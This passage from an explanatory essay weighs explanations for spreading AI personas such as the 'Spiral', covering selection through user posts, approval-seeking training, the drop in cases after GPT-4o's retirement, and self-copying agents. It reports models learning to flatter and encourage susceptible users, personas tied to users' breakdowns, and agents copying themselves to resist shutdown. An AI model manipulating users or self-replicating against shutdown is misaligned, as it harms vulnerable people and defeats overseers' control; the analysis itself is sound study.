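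Another difficulty, which Douglas acknowledges, is that patterns of text can mix freely. If a user takes a name from one persona, a doctrine from a second and a writing style from a third, the result belongs to no single lineage, and selection has trouble building on earlier improvements. Douglas guesses that mixing will be limited because a strong sense of identity seems to help personas spread. But one commenter on Lopez's post thought the themes had probably come together from several older sources, including Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The commenter also thought they would recombine in another form if developers removed the current one.

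Harm might also help a persona spread. Douglas points out that a user's psychotic breakdown attracts attention, much as the executions in Trier helped to publicise beliefs about witches. If that attention helps the persona spread, selection through public posts could favour more harm than the trade-off hypothesis suggests. One reason for doubt is that most accounts get little engagement, and people can't pick up a persona from posts they never read. Newspaper stories reach far more people, but they usually present the persona as a warning.

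The objection that best fits the facts is that ordinary commercial incentives are enough to explain these personas. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that "vaguely spiritual nonsense" is common in training data and keeps some users extremely engaged. A model trained to win approval could therefore learn to produce it for the users who respond to it, even if no pattern had evolved to spread. This is plausible because experiments with simulated users have shown that a model can learn to encourage only those who reward encouragement. TechRepublic also cites Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved open models away from their usual assistant persona, while coding and writing tasks did so much less.

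If users were passing personas on effectively, new cases should continue on other models once GPT-4o is gone, but they should become rare if GPT-4o was producing most of them. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reports that posts about the Spiral fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

About half of the accounts that Lopez first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject, but this doesn't show that the personas were still spreading, since an infection can persist in people who already have it long after it stops reaching anyone new. The fall suggests that the personas depended much more on one company's model than on users' efforts to recruit one another. It doesn't prove the commercial explanation, because interest had been declining since the previous August and newer models can still produce similar personas under some conditions.

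### Spread between agents

This could change as more AI agents act for long periods without a person reading what they write. *Personality self-replicators* (March 2026) argues that agents defined by a few small text files could copy themselves far more easily than a model could copy its weights, and might be as hard to shut down as computer viruses. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and Zimmerman, August 2026) reports that harmful instructions spread less well between AI agents than harmless ones, although some harmful ones still spread.

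The training that makes most models refuse harmful requests may also make them less likely to pass harmful instructions on. If that explains the difference, the training would offer little protection among open models whose safeguards people have removed.
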